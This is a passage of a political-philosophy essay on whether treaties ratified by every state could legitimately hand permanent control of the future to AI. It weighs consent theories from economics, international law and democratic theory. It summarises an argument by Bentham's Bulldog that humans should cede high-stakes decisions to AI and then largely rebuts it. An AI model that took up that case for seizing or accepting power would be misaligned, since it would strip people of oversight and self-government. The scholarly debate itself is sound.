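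Even if states met all four conditions, Christiano's argument would not easily apply to a permanent handover. He defends state consent as the best arrangement for the present and the medium term. In the long run he hopes for more centralised democratic institutions, perhaps a world federation, though he thinks trying to create one even in the next couple of hundred years would be self-defeating. He expects people to improve on a system of separate states, whereas a handover would let that system make a final decision. A handover would also end the experimentation that partly justifies requiring consent, because no group of states could try a different arrangement or leave. Someone could reply that states are the only representatives available if the choice has to be made soon. That is a good reason to consult them, but also to postpone anything irreversible.

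### Unanimity as protection

The economic argument begins with the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. In 1896 he proposed that a parliament should vote on each public expense together with the taxes to pay for it, and approve them only with nearly unanimous support. If a project is worth more than it costs, Wicksell reasoned, there must be some way of sharing the cost that leaves everyone better off. He did not insist on complete unanimity because that would let a single member block anything.

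The American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed the idea in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagine a person choosing a voting rule without knowing which side of future votes they will be on. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they weigh two costs that depend on how many members must agree before the group can act.

The external cost is what a member expects to lose through the actions of others. It is highest if any one member can act for the whole group, and it falls as more members must agree. It reaches zero under unanimity, since nobody would willingly accept an uncompensated loss they could prevent. The decision cost is the time and effort needed to reach agreement. It rises as more members must agree, and rises steeply near unanimity. When everyone must agree, the others cannot turn to someone else if a member asks too much,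 as they could under a less demanding rule, so each member has a reason to hold out for a better deal.

The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs. Buchanan and Tullock note in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only decision costs mattered.

An invented example shows how the balance can change. Five states must decide how many of them, k, have to agree before they can act together. Each state's external cost is 4(5−k) and its decision cost is 0.7k², in arbitrary units. The last column shows the total if the external cost is ten times as high.

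| Assents needed (k) | External cost | Decision cost | Total | Total with tenfold external cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.7 | 16.7 | 160.7 |
| 2 | 12 | 2.8 | 14.8 | 122.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.3 | 14.3 | 86.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 11.2 | 15.2 | 51.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

In the original case, the total cost is lowest when three of the five states must assent. Requiring a fifth assent rather than four adds 6.3 to the decision cost, which is more than the external cost of 4 that it removes. When external costs are ten times as high, the fifth assent removes an external cost of 40, and the total is lowest when all five states must assent.

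The argument for requiring universal ratification is that any weaker rule would let some states impose a handover on others, and an unwilling state's loss could be enormous. On this view, avoiding that loss is worth even a very long negotiation, so every state should have to agree. If they all do, no state expects an uncompensated loss or has grounds to object.

Buchanan and Tullock reach a similar conclusion for decisions that could severely damage a person's rights. Their example is zoning, where changing the permitted use of a plot may require nearly all the neighbouring owners to agree. They think that without such protection, a person might sensibly prefer no collective action at all.

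Irreversibility strengthens the argument. If a law can be repealed, it harms the losers only until they can change it. Buchanan and Tullock also explain in *The Rule of Unanimity* that people can reasonably accept majority rule because they expect a long series of votes and may gain back in some what they lose in others. After a permanent handover, there might be no later votes in which to recover a loss.

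The results depend heavily on the assumed costs, however. If the same formula for decision costs applied to 197 states, getting the last state's consent would add about 275 units of cost, so unanimity would no longer be the best rule even with the tenfold external cost. The formula may also understate these costs. Buchanan and Tullock suggest that in large groups, bargaining costs under unanimity might approach infinity once they include the value of agreements never reached.

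The example also assumes that inaction is harmless, so states that fail to agree bear only the negotiation costs. Suppose instead that each state would lose 100 units if they failed to agree, and that the chance of failure is 50 per cent when five must assent, 10 per cent when four must, and zero otherwise. With the tenfold external cost, the totals become 67.5 for five assents and 61.2 for four, so requiring four is better. Buchanan and Tullock allow for such losses, as missed opportunities and as the continuing costs of leaving an activity in private hands, but these losses are easy to overlook in the basic model.

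Whether inaction is harmless depends on the treaty. If states fail to ratify a treaty permitting a handover, humans keep control for the time being and can reconsider later. A supporter of a handover would point to the diseases that AI might have cured in the meantime, and an opponent might worry that competition will transfer control to AI anyway. Still, the main danger of a treaty permitting a handover is that states will ratify it, whereas the main danger of a treaty banning one is that they won't. The argument therefore supports requiring unanimity to permit a handover, or to lift a ban on one, much more than it supports requiring unanimity to impose the ban.

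A veto also protects people less than it protects governments. Buchanan and Tullock's external cost falls to zero under unanimity because each person can refuse a decision that would harm them. When states hold the veto, a government can accept a loss to its citizens in return for a benefit to itself. It can also misjudge a technology it barely understands and consent to something that harms its own state.

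### The precedent from climate engineering

Climate engineering is deliberate intervention in the climate to counter global warming. One method, solar radiation management, could involve spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight into space. Like a handover, it would affect everyone, and nobody could opt out. In 2009 David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer proposed ethical rules for climate engineering research, based on the rules for medical experiments, which require the subjects' consent. Under their proposal, researchers should likewise get the global public's consent before experimenting on the climate, and governments could give that consent on behalf of their people.

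This proposal is the nearest earlier use of the idea that every state's consent could authorise a choice for everyone. Its reasoning seems to apply more strongly to a handover, which would affect people more deeply than a climate experiment and could last forever. But consent was only one of its three requirements. Researchers also had to protect people's basic rights while seeking a favourable and fair balance of risks and benefits, and had to keep each experiment as small and short as its purpose allowed.

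Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, examines what consent could mean in such a case:

- Explicit consent requires people actually to agree. Nobody could obtain it from everyone on Earth, let alone from future generations, and it is doubtful that people choose freely when they cannot opt out.
- Implied consent infers agreement from people's acceptance of similar risks elsewhere. This requires some way of showing that the risks really are similar, and it gives a great deal of power to the experts who make the comparison.
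- Hypothetical consent asks what people would agree to under suitable conditions. It is much easier to claim, but it is unclear why an agreement that nobody made should bind anyone.

Ratification would give the explicit consent of states, but most individuals would have consented at best indirectly, by accepting their government's authority to decide. Wong points out that whether this is enough depends partly on what one thinks democracy requires. Someone who believes elected representatives can legitimately decide for the public may accept indirect consent, while someone who thinks those affected must take part directly probably will not. The first view would support the case for universal ratification only for states whose governments actually represent their people.

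Morrow and his colleagues had by then changed their minds. In *Political Legitimacy in Decisions about Experiments in Solar Radiation Management*, they argue that the medical analogy fails in an important respect. A patient can join an antidepressant trial without enrolling anyone else, but nobody can take part in a large climate experiment unless everybody does. Requiring each person's consent would make such experiments impossible. Yet governments add fluoride to drinking water and run national pension schemes without everyone's agreement. For collective decisions like these, they now ask whether the institution has the right to decide.

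Their test comes from the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane. The institution must have the continuing consent of democratic states, avoid serious injustice, keep to its mission and do more good than the available alternatives. It must also be open enough for the public to monitor and challenge it. Since much of the world's population lives under undemocratic governments, Morrow and colleagues are reluctant to call an institution legitimate unless at least the larger undemocratic states consent too.

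In the revised account, consent by states is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the UN General Assembly voted unanimously to put technical experts in charge. Even if the experts governed well, the arrangement would be illegitimate if the public could not monitor and sanction them. Morrow and colleagues compare such an arrangement to a benevolent dictatorship that took office with public approval. They make this argument about bodies that would supervise experiments, and add that decisions to deploy the technology might have to meet stricter conditions.

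Defenders of universal ratification could answer that states could write monitoring, appeals and a right of removal into a treaty on AI. But humans would then keep the final say, so the treaty would authorise a delegation to AI that they could revoke, rather than a handover.

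## The view that authority does not need every state

National parliaments pass laws without every member's agreement, and few people think those laws lack authority. Critics of unanimity ask why treaties should be different. Some object that vetoes prevent too much good, and others argue that states have no right to refuse certain kinds of cooperation. If they are right, a treaty on AI could be legitimate even if one government refused to join. But someone can support binding unwilling states to a ban on superintelligence without accepting that anyone may bind them to a handover to AI.

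### The reforms that a consent rule blocks

Guzman (2012) argues in *Against Consent* that international law relies too heavily on consent. If every affected state must agree, a rule can pass only if it leaves none of them worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. Many useful reforms meet only the weaker test of Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, which requires the winners to gain more than the losers lose but doesn't require them to compensate the losers.

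Suppose a reform would gain one state 10 and a second 6, but a third would lose 2. The net gain would be 14, yet the third state would refuse. If the first state paid it 3, the results would be 7, 6 and 1, and all three could accept. In theory, as Wicksell saw, payments like this can make any reform with a net gain acceptable to every state, but the bargaining gets harder as the number of states grows. Guzman notes that 23 states negotiated the original post-war trade agreement, while the Doha Round, with more than 150, had gone on for a decade without any sign of a deal.

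Guzman considers three reasons for requiring consent anyway. The first is that states are more likely to obey rules they have accepted. He replies that states also break rules they have agreed to, and that a rule can do good even when states often break it, as they do the ban on war crimes. The second is legitimacy, but he argues that in most settings people would regard a unanimity rule as illegitimate because it lets a small minority overrule everyone else. The third, which he takes most seriously, is protection against harmful rules. He answers that a veto favours the status quo whether a reform is harmful or is beneficial but leaves someone worse off.

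His main example is fishing on the high seas. A state that catches more fish keeps the whole catch, while all fishing states share the loss as the stock shrinks. All of them would do better under a common limit, but each would do best if the others accepted the limit and it did not. At a UN conference in 1958, states agreed that modern fishing was endangering stocks, but they accepted little more than a duty to have "reasonable regard" for one another's interests and to negotiate over conservation. An international body to allocate quotas would not have solved the problem, because a state could refuse to join.

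Iceland broke the deadlock by acting alone. It claimed exclusive fishing rights within 12 miles of its coast, cut the lines of British boats that ignored the claim, and arrested fishermen. Britain recognised the limit in 1961. Iceland extended its claim to 50 miles in 1972. The International Court of Justice ruled in Britain's favour, but Iceland extended the claim again in 1975, to 200 miles. By 1982, 55 states had declared exclusive economic zones of 200 miles and another 22 had declared fishing zones of the same width, despite opposition from Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea then adopted the 200-mile zone. Each coastal state now had a reason to conserve the stocks in its own waters, but fish that crossed the boundary still caused conflict, and in 1995 Canada seized a Spanish trawler 245 miles off Newfoundland.

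States eventually consented to the new rule, but only after Iceland and others took away the option of keeping the old one. Guzman sees the same pattern in the founding of the World Trade Organization. Developing countries that disliked its rules on patents and copyright could not stay in the old trading system, because the other members were abandoning it. He admits this tactic can feel like coercion, and compares it to a thief's offer of "your money or your life".

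If a few states built AI systems so powerful that no other country could keep its present independence, the rest might ratify a handover to AI because refusing would no longer protect anything. Universal ratification would then mostly be evidence of what the leading states had already done.

Guzman proposes a modest replacement for consent. He thinks a world legislature is utopian for now, and that the UN Security Council cannot do much more while its five permanent members hold vetoes. He would give more weight to the decisions of international courts and to "soft law", the declarations, guidelines and codes of conduct that international organisations issue without formally binding anyone. States would face more pressure to comply, but they could still ignore an organisation or leave it. He rejects unlimited delegation of authority, partly because correcting an organisation's mistakes would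 normally take unanimous consent.

This would not be enough to authorise a handover, and Guzman's argument for relaxing consent is also weaker when applied to one. He has in mind policies that leave a few states slightly worse off, and he accepts that some harmful rules will pass so that more good ones can. That trade-off is much harder to accept when a mistake would be permanent.

Guzman describes a similar trade-off in the "doomsday" approach, a treaty that binds nobody unless everybody joins. It removes the temptation to stay out while others comply, but any state that prefers no agreement can defeat it. A handover treaty that required universal ratification would have this design. Guzman considers its fragility a serious drawback, but someone who fears a handover might consider it the treaty's best feature.

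### Formal consent and informal power

In *The Decay of Consent*, Krisch (2014) found that international law still rested largely on state consent, but that states were increasingly bypassing it. He examined competition law, climate change and the financing of terrorism, and found that decisions had moved to informal bodies and to governments acting alone. In these settings, consent mattered less and hierarchy was often pronounced.

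No world treaty governs mergers, but in 2001 the European Commission blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, even though both companies were American and the United States had approved the deal. Rules on terrorist financing come largely from the Financial Action Task Force, a body with a few dozen members. Countries outside it also follow its standards, because an unfavourable listing can make foreign banks wary of dealing with them.

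Such arrangements may favour powerful states, and Krisch himself suggests that most states lose control in the shift away from consent. Benvenisti and Downs (2014), in *Comment on Nico Krisch, “The Decay of Consent”*, reply that he overstates how much weaker states had to lose. In their view, consent never did much to restrain powerful states, which could get what they wanted by choosing among many overlapping treaties and institutions. They cite the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who likened most states' consent to clicking "I Agree" on a software licence, because a state has no realistic option of staying out or leaving.

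Benvenisti and Downs therefore think that the open decline of consent may protect weaker states better than the formality of consent did. When powerful governments can no longer claim that everyone agreed, critics can demand reasons, hearings and some form of accountability. This is plausible as long as powerful states need others' cooperation, and Benvenisti and Downs point out that even the strongest do, for problems such as climate change. After a handover, the AI systems in charge might not need any state's cooperation, and then nobody could hold them accountable for their decisions.

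Krisch's findings describe how states behave, so they cannot show that informal decisions have moral authority. They do give a reason to distrust universal ratification, since two or three governments might settle the terms of a handover privately and then present the treaty to the others as a formality.

Cooperation also differs from one problem to another. *From Contract to Status*, another comment on Krisch's article, credits him with a useful way of deciding when methods that bypass consent are warranted. He separates global public goods by how states produce them:

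- A single-best-effort good needs only one capable provider. Deflecting an asteroid would be an example.
- An aggregate-effort good depends on the total of everyone's contributions, as with cutting greenhouse gas emissions.
- A weakest-link good depends on whoever does least. One country that fails to contain a disease can spread it to the rest.

Preventing superintelligence is close to a weakest-link good, because one capable state that kept building could undo the restraint of all the others. That is a practical reason to bind even unwilling states, at least those with enough computing power to matter. There is no such reason to make every state join a handover, since one country, or possibly one company, might be able to hand over the future for everybody. The others would need protection from that decision.

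### When a state may not refuse

Christiano argues from what states owe one another rather than, as Guzman does, from how much good a rule would do. His defence of state consent already included an exception for morally mandatory aims, which states have a duty to pursue whether they want to or not, and he applied that exception to global warming in *Climate change and state consent* (2015). The political philosopher Anna Stilz builds on his argument in *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance* (2024), a paper on future climate institutions. As she presents it, avoiding environmental catastrophe is a mandatory aim, so if a state refuses to cooperate on unreasonable grounds, its refusal does not make the other states' institution illegitimate.

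This view depends on which refusals are unreasonable. Stilz's example of an unreasonable one is the first President Bush's statement in 1992 that the American way of life was not up for negotiation. She objects that it did not acknowledge the harm American emissions did to other people. A poor country may reasonably insist on burning coal if it has no other way to develop, but not once other countries offer enough help with renewable energy. Whether a refusal is reasonable can therefore depend on the treaty's terms.

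Stilz calls an institution legitimate if it has a moral permission to make rules and attach significant costs to breaking them, and if others have a duty not to interfere with its work. She argues that an international climate authority would be legitimate if it met four conditions:

1. The authority is needed to define and enforce rules of morally mandatory cooperation. These must be rules that help to constitute a global society in which individuals and peoples can equally govern themselves.
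2. Its legislation meets minimal standards of substantive justice.
3. A qualified majority of representatives of the world's peoples authorises it multilaterally.
4. Its authority is limited, so that self-governing peoples can still arrange their institutions according to their own priorities and values.

She offers these conditions as jointly sufficient, so an institution that failed one of them might still be legitimate on other grounds. The qualified majority is meant to stop a large bloc from dominating vulnerable groups. It might, for example, have to include most peoples of the global North and of the global South, most indigenous peoples, or a majority in each region. A major climate law approved by this majority would bind every people, including those that voted against it.

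The conditions come from an analogy with individual freedom. People should be free to choose their work, religion and relationships, but not to injure others. Stilz argues that peoples likewise have a right to decide how to govern themselves, but no right to make other countries uninhabitable. States that disagree in good faith about what they owe one another need a common institution in which all the world's peoples have a voice, so that the strongest states do not simply enforce their own answer.

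States that authorise the institution must respect basic justice, respond to public opinion, and give their people some way to remove the government. Their support must also continue, and Stilz would take its withdrawal as strong evidence that the institution was no longer legitimate. Where a government does not represent its people, she would bring in other representatives, such as civil society groups.

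She sets two limits on coercing a state that refuses. A public process must first show that the state's objections are unreasonable. Other states may then use tariffs or trade sanctions, but they may not directly take over government within its territory.

### Why a ban and a handover differ

Stilz writes only about climate governance, but her reasoning extends fairly naturally to a ban on superintelligence. If building it carries a serious risk of killing or subjugating people everywhere, a state that builds it endangers foreigners, much as a high-emitting state does. Sovereignty would not give the state a right to make that choice. States would disagree about which systems were too dangerous, how to inspect data centres and when research could resume, so they would need a common authority to decide. If that authority met Stilz's conditions, it could bind a state that had voted against the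 ban.

Governments could dispute the factual premise. A government might sincerely believe that the danger is small, or that a ban would cause more deaths by delaying medicines than it prevented. It might also suspect that countries with advanced AI wanted to preserve their lead. The public process Stilz requires would let governments raise these objections, and her example of coal suggests how to meet some of them. If the parties shared the benefits of safer systems, such as those used to develop drugs, a poorer state would have less reason to refuse. Without such an offer, its refusal might be reasonable.

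A duty to help prevent catastrophe does not by itself include a duty to accept a new ruler. Binding a state to a ban stops it from endangering other countries. A state that rejects a handover does not endanger others, and binding it to one imposes a new ruler on it, which may be impossible to undo.

A permanent handover would also fit poorly with Stilz's other requirements. The continuing support of representative states would mean little if they could no longer withdraw it. An AI might leave peoples free to run their own affairs, but only for as long as it chose to. Stilz holds that a person may give someone else control over the central choices of her life if she does so freely and can take that control back. She also denies that international institutions may claim authority over a people merely because they consider themselves better at making decisions. She thinks that ruling a people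 on that ground treats them as wards, yet the most common argument for giving power to AI is that it would make better decisions.

The asymmetry has an exception. If humans were very likely to destroy civilisation by staying in control, and only a handover could prevent it, refusing would endanger everyone. The duty that supports a ban might then also support a handover. But supporters of a handover would have to show that nothing less would work. If the danger came from AI, a ban would address it more directly. If it came from war or engineered disease, states could use AI to detect threats and advise governments while keeping the power to switch it off. A handover would be morally required only if such measures were bound to fail, or if humans had some other duty they could not fulfil while in charge.

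The same reasoning applies to lifting a ban. A state that votes to keep a ban is not refusing to help prevent a catastrophe, so the argument for overriding its vote is weaker than the argument for imposing the ban on it. But if the danger turned out to be exaggerated, a few cautious governments could keep a mistaken ban in place for decades, which is the bias towards the status quo that Guzman criticises.

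### The argument that a handover is required

Probably the strongest argument that humans have a duty to give up control comes from *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), an essay by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog. It appeared in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation where he had been a visiting scholar. He argues that humans should let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, provided those systems reflect on moral questions and change their values in response to good arguments. He discusses whether this would be desirable, but not whether some states could impose it on others.

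He does not propose a handover now. First, there should be strong evidence that the systems are not secretly scheming. They should be far more intelligent than people and better at philosophy than the best humans, with stable preferences that they are willing to revise. They should also have proved themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company, and then spent a period advising humans on larger ones.

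He thinks such systems, if they existed, would outperform human leaders in virtue, intelligence and speed. Evolution shaped human character without regard to morality, while developers can train AI to be compassionate and honest. Advanced technology may also force decisions that are too complex or too urgent for people to make well. He argues that merely consulting the AI would waste much of the benefit, because people would reject its advice where their own moral errors were greatest. Giving humans a veto would be like letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen at chess.

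To show what is at stake, he compares three possible futures. In the first and best, AI organises the world according to the correct moral values. If no values are objectively correct, AI could still bring about the second, in which it follows a compromise among reasonable values. In the third, which he expects if humans stay in control, nobody organises the world around any considered moral view. He guesses that the second future would be worth less than a tenth of the first, and the third less than a tenth of the second. Together these guesses imply that continued human control would lose more than 99 per cent of the value the future could have.

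Most of that value would belong to digital minds, conscious beings that exist as software. They could eventually vastly outnumber humans, and past societies' treatment of outsiders suggests that humans might neglect or abuse digital minds. Bentham's Bulldog therefore argues that disenfranchisement is also a reason for a handover. Humans would lose political power, but without a handover they might deny it to billions of digital beings for every human alive. One way to hand over control would be to give such beings political rights and let them become the majority.

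He says humans could keep the solar system while AI directed the use of distant space, which few people have plans for. He also doubts that having a say matters much in itself. People do not expect a vote on cancer treatments they know nothing about, and most voters know little about the policies they vote on. Even if disenfranchisement is a harm, he thinks the benefits would outweigh it, just as taking one person's vote would be justified if it prevented a war that would wipe out a continent.

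If all this is correct, a supporter could try to complete the argument in Christiano's terms by saying that states have a duty to prevent suffering on such a scale and that only a handover can prevent it. A state that refuses would then be acting unreasonably, and the others would be allowed to bind it.

The argument depends heavily on its numbers, which Bentham's Bulldog presents as guesses. They also combine two very different kinds of value. Many people would accept a duty not to torture or enslave conscious software, but far fewer would accept a duty to fill space with happy digital minds, especially if humans had to give up self-government to do it. The first duty is the more plausible reason for coercing a state, but it supports a narrower rule, such as a ban on abusing digital minds, or on creating them until there is a way to protect them. Bentham's Bulldog could reply that humans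 would not keep to such a rule for long. That might be true, but it would need evidence, and international bans on slavery suggest that people can sometimes extend protection to those they once excluded.

### Good outcomes and the right to impose them

Even if Bentham's Bulldog is right about the outcome, inferring that anyone had the right to impose it would commit what Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy. Stilz considers an international version of this problem, in which the United States, the European Union and China form a "climate club", write good rules and penalise every country that breaks them, without giving the others a say. She thinks the excluded countries would have a serious complaint even if the club solved the climate problem. She compares the club to a benevolent dictator or an occupying army, which most democratic theorists would say lacks legitimate authority however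 well it rules.

Her objection is especially strong because she considers the club's aim morally mandatory. If achieving a mandatory aim does not give three governments the right to rule without representation, the promise of achieving a much more disputed one can hardly give that right to an AI or its sponsors. Bentham's Bulldog compares a handover to electing representatives, but voters can remove representatives who disappoint them.

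He could answer that this begs the question. If political participation serves only to produce good decisions, nobody loses anything important when a better decision-maker takes over. Stilz would reply that people also have an interest in not living under a power that ignores their judgement, however well it treats them. This disagreement is hard to settle by argument because each side starts from a value the other rejects.

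The purely outcome-based view, however, implies that a handover needs no treaty at all, which many of its supporters may not want. A company that correctly believed its AI would govern well could act in secret, and the lack of consent would count against it only as a source of practical trouble. Bentham's Bulldog does want safeguards against power grabs, including an international project or a requirement that several companies' AI systems agree, because the people who seize power might install AI that serves their own interests. On his account, then, wide agreement is valuable as protection against error and abuse.

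There is still good reason to want every state's consent. Nobody will know in advance that a particular AI has the right values, and the people most confident that it does may be those who built it. A state asked to accept a handover would have to trust their assessment, possibly with no later chance to act on its own. Refusing seems reasonable in that position, even if the AI would have ruled well.

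His proposals that most weaken the objection also make the handover less complete. If humans kept the solar system under their own governments, they would keep much of the self-rule that Stilz wants to protect, though they would need some assurance that a far more powerful AI would respect the boundary. He also says that an early handover should ideally be reversible, through a legal process that would let humans take back control. Such an arrangement would meet Stilz's conditions more easily, but it would no longer be a handover.

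## The view that states cannot give their peoples' consent

Guzman and Stilz think that one government's refusal can count for too much. Other critics think that a government's agreement can count for too much as well, and their objection would stand even if all 197 states ratified. It starts from an everyday rule about agents. If a stranger signs a contract in a woman's name, she owes nothing under it. If her lawyer signs it within the powers she gave him, she has to keep it. Applied to a treaty handing the future to AI, the argument runs as follows:

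1. Consent binds the people who give it, and those whose agent gives it for them within the powers they granted.
2. A government is its people's agent only if they have authorised it and can hold it to account.
3. Many governments have no such authority from the people they rule.
4. Under international law, their ratifications count all the same.
5. Every state could therefore ratify a handover although much of humanity had never agreed to it, either in person or through anyone entitled to agree for them.

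### Whose signature counts in law

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a head of state, a head of government or a foreign minister can bind a state without producing proof of authority. A state may later escape a treaty on grounds such as error, fraud, corruption of its negotiator or coercion, but the Convention does not include a government's lack of popular support among those grounds.

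Under the traditional test of effective control, as Wilson (2016) explains in *“People Power” and the Problem of Sovereignty in International Law*, a government needs only the ability to secure habitual obedience, willing or not. Yet about two-thirds of the world's constitutions place sovereignty in the people, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights makes the people's will the basis of government authority. A military junta can therefore rule under a constitution that calls the people sovereign and still bind them internationally without consulting them.

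The test for recognising a government was once stricter, at least in words. In the 1790s Thomas Jefferson wanted the United States to recognise governments formed by "the will of the nation, substantially declared". According to the political theorist Maurice Cranston, whom Wilson cites, "will" later came to mean only consent in practice, and consent only acquiescence, which diplomats inferred from the absence of open revolt.

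The legal scholar Brad Roth defends effective control while admitting that it permits a country "to be ruled by its own thugs". He fears that if outsiders could judge whether a government reflected the popular will, powerful states would use this as a pretext to interfere. Formerly colonised countries have good reason to share that fear. The rule that a state's debts and treaties survive a change of government also has a practical justification, since each new regime could otherwise disown them. These are reasons for other states to deal with whoever is in charge, but they do not show that the population has agreed to anything.

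Recognising a government that lacks effective control has not always favoured the population either. Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in January 1979, after they had caused the deaths of well over a million Cambodians. The UN General Assembly let Khmer Rouge delegates keep Cambodia's seat, and in October 1980 the Khmer Rouge signed the two main UN human rights covenants in the country's name.

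### Rawls, Buchanan and Tesón

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the philosopher John Rawls imagines peoples, rather than states, agreeing on the principles that should govern relations between societies. A liberal people has a reasonably just democratic government, citizens united by what John Stuart Mill called "common sympathies", and a willingness to offer other peoples fair terms and keep to them. Traditional theories describe states as pursuing power and wealth and claiming the right to go to war for their own ends and to treat their populations as they like, but Rawls denies that any society has these rights.

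Rawls's standard for a liberal people's government is fairly strict. Citizens must have effective political and electoral control over it, and it must not serve large concentrations of private wealth that operate out of public view. A democracy whose AI companies in effect wrote its AI policy might fail this test. But Rawls also accepts "decent" peoples, whose undemocratic governments respect basic human rights and consult the groups that make up their society. He does not consider benevolent absolutisms well ordered because, although they respect human rights, they give their members no meaningful part in political decisions. A population living under a kindly AI would seem to fall into this last category.

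To work out the principles, Rawls imagines representatives who do not know how large, populous or strong their own people is. They try to protect its territory, security and free political institutions. They seem unlikely to accept a permanent handover, which would give up the institutions and leave the territory and security at the AI's discretion. The thought experiment can suggest that fair-minded representatives would refuse a handover, but it cannot replace a real agreement because no one has actually consented.

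Beitz (2000) objects that Rawls treats whole societies as moral agents with interests of their own. A people in this sense could gain from an agreement that harmed many of its members. Allen Buchanan (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, also objects that Rawls's rules are for peoples organised in their own states. Many real states contain several peoples, some of whom never wanted to belong.

Allen Buchanan challenges the authority of state consent more directly in his own theory. In *The Legitimacy of the International Legal System*, he argues that the consent of states cannot make that system legitimate, and that its legitimacy has to come from justice. In a 2006 article, he and Robert Keohane argue that many states have no legitimacy to pass on because they are undemocratic and abuse their citizens. Collecting more signatures from such governments would not supply the missing authority.

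Buchanan also thinks that the international legal system should be democratic, and denies only that majority voting by states would make it democratic. He would therefore not accept the argument, which a supporter of a handover might make, that a just AI would need no ratification because justice matters more than consent.

The legal philosopher Fernando Tesón goes further in his Kantian *A Philosophy of International Law* (1998). He holds that states have no moral standing apart from the people in them, and a government can claim sovereignty only if it represents its citizens and respects their rights. He also rejects Rawls's tolerance of decent but undemocratic governments, so he would count fewer ratifications as acts of a people than Rawls would.

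In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant wanted to forbid European dynasties from acquiring countries by marriage, inheritance or purchase, as they still did in his time. He argued that a state is a society of human beings and nobody else may dispose of it as if it were property. A ruler who ratified a handover to AI without his people's authority would be giving them away in much the same way, and for a Kantian it would make no difference that every other ruler had ratified it too.

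### What the consent of a democracy adds

Besson (2016) argues in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making* that democratic states, unlike others, may refuse obligations that international law would otherwise place on them. Her reason is that societies disagree, reasonably and persistently, and there is no worldwide democracy in which their members could settle these disagreements as equals. Disagreement within a country is a reason for majority voting, which gives each citizen an equal say. The nearest available substitute between countries is to respect each democratic state's right to refuse, which gives its people an equal voice and some protection against stronger countries.

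Governments that do not give their people an equal voice at home cannot use this argument. Besson is willing to see every state as a democracy in the making, but until a state meets minimum democratic standards, its refusal to consent does not release it from rules that have authority on other grounds.

Even a democracy's consent has to be free, fair and informed. For Besson, fairness includes equal rights to take part and vote in the negotiations, and information matters especially because countries differ in what they know as well as in what they value. She also answers the objection, which she attributes to Tesón among others, that a consent rule would let governments opt out of human rights. She argues that democratic consent has weight because people are equals, so no state can use it to escape absolute duties such as the ban on torture.

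Because Besson understands sovereignty as a kind of autonomy, she also concludes that a state, acting as a sovereign, can consent only to what enhances its autonomy. A fishing treaty can pass this test, because a country that accepts a quota gains some control over whether there will be fish. A permanent handover would fail it, because it would end a people's autonomy. A supporter could reply that AI might give individuals far more control over their own lives than any government has, but Besson is concerned with a people's ability to govern itself, which would still be lost.

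### Treaties that include autocracies

Suppose a hundred democracies and 97 autocracies ratify a handover. On Besson's account, the democracies' ratifications carry their peoples' voice if the other conditions are met. The autocracies' ratifications bind those states in law but are no evidence of what their populations want. The claim that nobody is left to ask once every state agrees is therefore false if even one government is unrepresentative, and further signatures from that government would not change this.

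Leaving the autocracies out would not help, since their people would then live under a handover that other countries had chosen. The democracies could wait for every country to become democratic or ask autocrats to allow supervised votes on the treaty, but either would be far harder to achieve than ratification.

An autocrat's lack of authority matters less when he refuses a handover than when he agrees to one. If a man falsely claims to manage a woman's house and turns down an offer for it, she still has the house, but she loses it if he makes a sale that cannot be undone. Similarly, an autocrat who rejects a handover, even from selfish motives, leaves his people able to accept one later under a government they choose. It is therefore consistent to discount an autocrat's consent while respecting his refusal.

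Autocracies' ratifications of the Montreal Protocol can have value even if the agency argument is right. A government that controls a country's chemical plants or data centres ought to stop them from harming people elsewhere, whether or not anyone elected it, and it can promise other governments to do so. Only a treaty authorising an AI to rule relies on the people's consent, because that consent is supposed to give the AI its right to rule.

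People who put up with an autocratic government can plausibly be said to have tacitly accepted what it signs only if they could do otherwise. Wilson thinks that they sometimes can, and that when a mass nonviolent movement withdraws a population's cooperation, international law should take account of it. She cites a study by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan of 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to change a regime, expel an occupier or secede. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. The usual explanation is that even a brutal regime relies on soldiers, police officers and civil servants, who can stop obeying it.

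AI systems that ran the administration and the armed forces would not depend on any of these people, so a handover would remove the main way a population could later disown its dictator's signature.

### The limits of an elected government's mandate

Even if all 197 governments were model democracies, their power to ratify a handover would be doubtful. Voters elect a government to run the country for a few years, and its successors can usually undo what it does. Someone who gives her brother power of attorney over her finances has not authorised him to give away everything she owns.

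John Locke made this argument about legislatures in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). A legislature, he wrote, cannot transfer the power to make laws to anyone else, because the people delegated that power to it "only to make laws, and not to make legislators". Locke also thought that if a ruler or legislature delivered its people into subjection to a foreign power, this dissolved the government and left the people free to set up another. On his view, a parliament that ratified a handover would lose its own authority without passing any to the AI.

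Modern legislatures do delegate some lawmaking, but they can take it back, as Britain did by leaving the European Union in 2020. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set a limit on such delegation in its 2009 ruling on the EU's Lisbon Treaty. It allowed Germany to ratify the treaty, provided parliament was given stronger rights, but held that no German institution could give up the country's sovereign statehood by joining a European federal state. Because that transfer would be irrevocable, the German people would have to decide on it directly. The same reasoning would seem to bar a parliament from ratifying a permanent handover to AI.

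The union of Scotland and England is an awkward case for Locke's view. In 1707 the Scottish parliament ratified a treaty of union that abolished the parliament itself. There was no popular vote, and many petitions from around the country had opposed the union. A strict Lockean should say that the parliament had no right to do this, yet hardly anyone now thinks that Westminster's laws for Scotland have been void ever since. This is probably because later Scots came to accept the union by taking part in its politics, and could still reconsider it, as they did in the 2014 referendum. A decision made without a mandate can become legitimate if people remain able to reject it. People could not reject a permanent handover to AI once it had happened, so it would need a mandate beforehand.

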